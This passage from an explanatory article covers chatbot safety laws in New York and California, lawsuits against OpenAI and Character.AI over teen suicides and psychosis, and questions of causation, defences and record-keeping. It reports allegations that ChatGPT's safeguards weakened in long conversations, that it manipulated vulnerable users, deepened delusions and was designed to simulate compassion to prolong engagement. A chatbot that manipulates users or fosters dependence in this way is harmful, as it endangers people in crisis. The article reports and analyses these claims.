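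The 12-hour rule would make it harder for a chatbot to deepen a bond by recalling old confidences. But it could also stop a chatbot from using a teenager's earlier disclosure of a suicide plan to recognise danger in a later question, as OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to do. California's definition of memory makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's ban does not. New York's attorney general can issue rules under the law and may be able to resolve this.

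Neither state requires test conversations to be a particular length. A company covered by Adam's Law must assess the risks to children, summarise its test results and explain its methods before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must justify relying only on public benchmarks, but it could presumably still submit tests of five turns. Larger companies must also complete independent audits by 2029, which must describe how the company tested its safeguards. An auditor might reasonably question whether a guardrail against degradation works if nobody has tested it in a long conversation.

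These measures do little for adults like Gordon, who was 40. Adults benefit from the newer protections mainly where a company can't or doesn't establish its users' ages and has to treat everyone as a minor.

### What the lawsuits claim

Most of the private suits against OpenAI combine several legal theories. Plaintiffs who claim defective design argue that the product itself is unreasonably dangerous. California courts ask whether it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. A failure-to-warn claim concerns a danger the company knew or should have known about and didn't disclose. Negligence concerns the company's conduct, including how carefully it tested the product and what it did when problems appeared.

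OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and lawyers can use this to support all three claims. They can argue that the product should have had a limit or an automatic stop, that OpenAI should have warned users sooner, and that a careful company would have found and fixed the weakness before release. The date matters for the warning claim because the statement came four months after Raine's death but two months before Gordon's. OpenAI could point out that the risk was public by the time of Gordon's last conversation. His family could answer that a post on a company website does little to warn someone using the app.

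In a product liability suit over a chatbot, the court first has to decide whether the chatbot is a product. In May 2025, in the suit over Sewell Setzer III's death, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the app caused the death. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided that question.

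The Raine and Gordon cases are both part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a California proceeding that coordinates similar suits before one court. Their accounts of OpenAI's conduct are allegations, not findings. On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expected to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of conversations that allegedly convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. In the others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused their psychosis, from which they are recovering.

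Two days earlier, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia had each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026), all eight accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to protect vulnerable users. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong engagement, including with minors. OpenAI says it has safeguards and keeps strengthening them.

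Money damages would let OpenAI decide what to change. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could directly change how ChatGPT behaves in conversations with every user. Gordon's mother wants one that would make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide. A court would have to weigh that against the risk of cutting off someone in crisis.

OpenAI's defences vary with the case. It has disputed that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, and has argued that he broke its terms of use by discussing self-harm and found information about suicide elsewhere. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

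The argument about knowledge gives companies a reason not to check whole sessions for danger, because a company that checks will find it harder to say later that it didn't know. In Raine's case, OpenAI's own classifier had allegedly flagged 377 messages. Parts of Adam's Law create the same incentive. The duty to alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line begins only once the company "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat. Laws that require detection, such as New York's companion law, make it riskier for a company not to check.

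### Proving that a conversation caused harm

In a civil case, the person suing generally has to show that their account is more likely true than not. California courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened anyway. In a case about a long conversation, the person suing has to show both that the product's design led to the harmful replies and that those replies contributed to what the user did.

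Experiments can help with the first link. An expert could replay Gordon's last conversation with the memory removed, or with the chatbot's earlier bad replies corrected, and see whether the next replies improved. A safer reply in a single rerun could be due to chance or to a missing part of the original product, as in Moore and colleagues' replay of GPT-4o. The expert would therefore need to run both the original and changed versions many times, preferably with the same version of the model and the same hidden instructions that Gordon's chatbot had.

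No experiment can show what a user would have done without the chatbot. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's suicide, often treating it as an independent act unless it was foreseeable or the defendant had a special duty of care. Each side therefore looks for evidence about the rest of the user's life. OpenAI stresses that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Habib's lawyers stress that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The failure to find another cause makes their account more plausible, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot was a cause.

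An existing illness doesn't rule out a claim, since a defendant can be liable for making a vulnerable person worse. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened delusions he had already told it about. He would have to show what harm ChatGPT caused beyond what his illness would have caused without it.

Anyone suing under SB 243 must also show that the injury was "a result of a violation". A family whose child never received the three-hour reminder would have to show that the missing reminder contributed to the harm, but nobody has yet shown that such reminders prevent harm. The eight states may have an easier task here, because consumer protection law generally lets a state act against deceptive claims without proving that they caused a particular person's injury.

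Both sides in a lawsuit need the full conversation. A family needs it to show who first raised suicide, when a phrase took on its second meaning and whether the chatbot's replies changed before the user's did. OpenAI needs it to show the referrals and objections that a complaint leaves out. Besides the visible messages, an expert needs the stored memories, the company's instructions, the model version and the classifier scores to reconstruct what the model read and what the company could have known.

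Adam's Law will require companies to keep some of these records for at least three years once they have sent a crisis alert about a child or know that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The duty covers records that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. A company could read that as including the last message in a case like Gordon's but not the earlier pages about a bedtime book, which readers need to understand the message.
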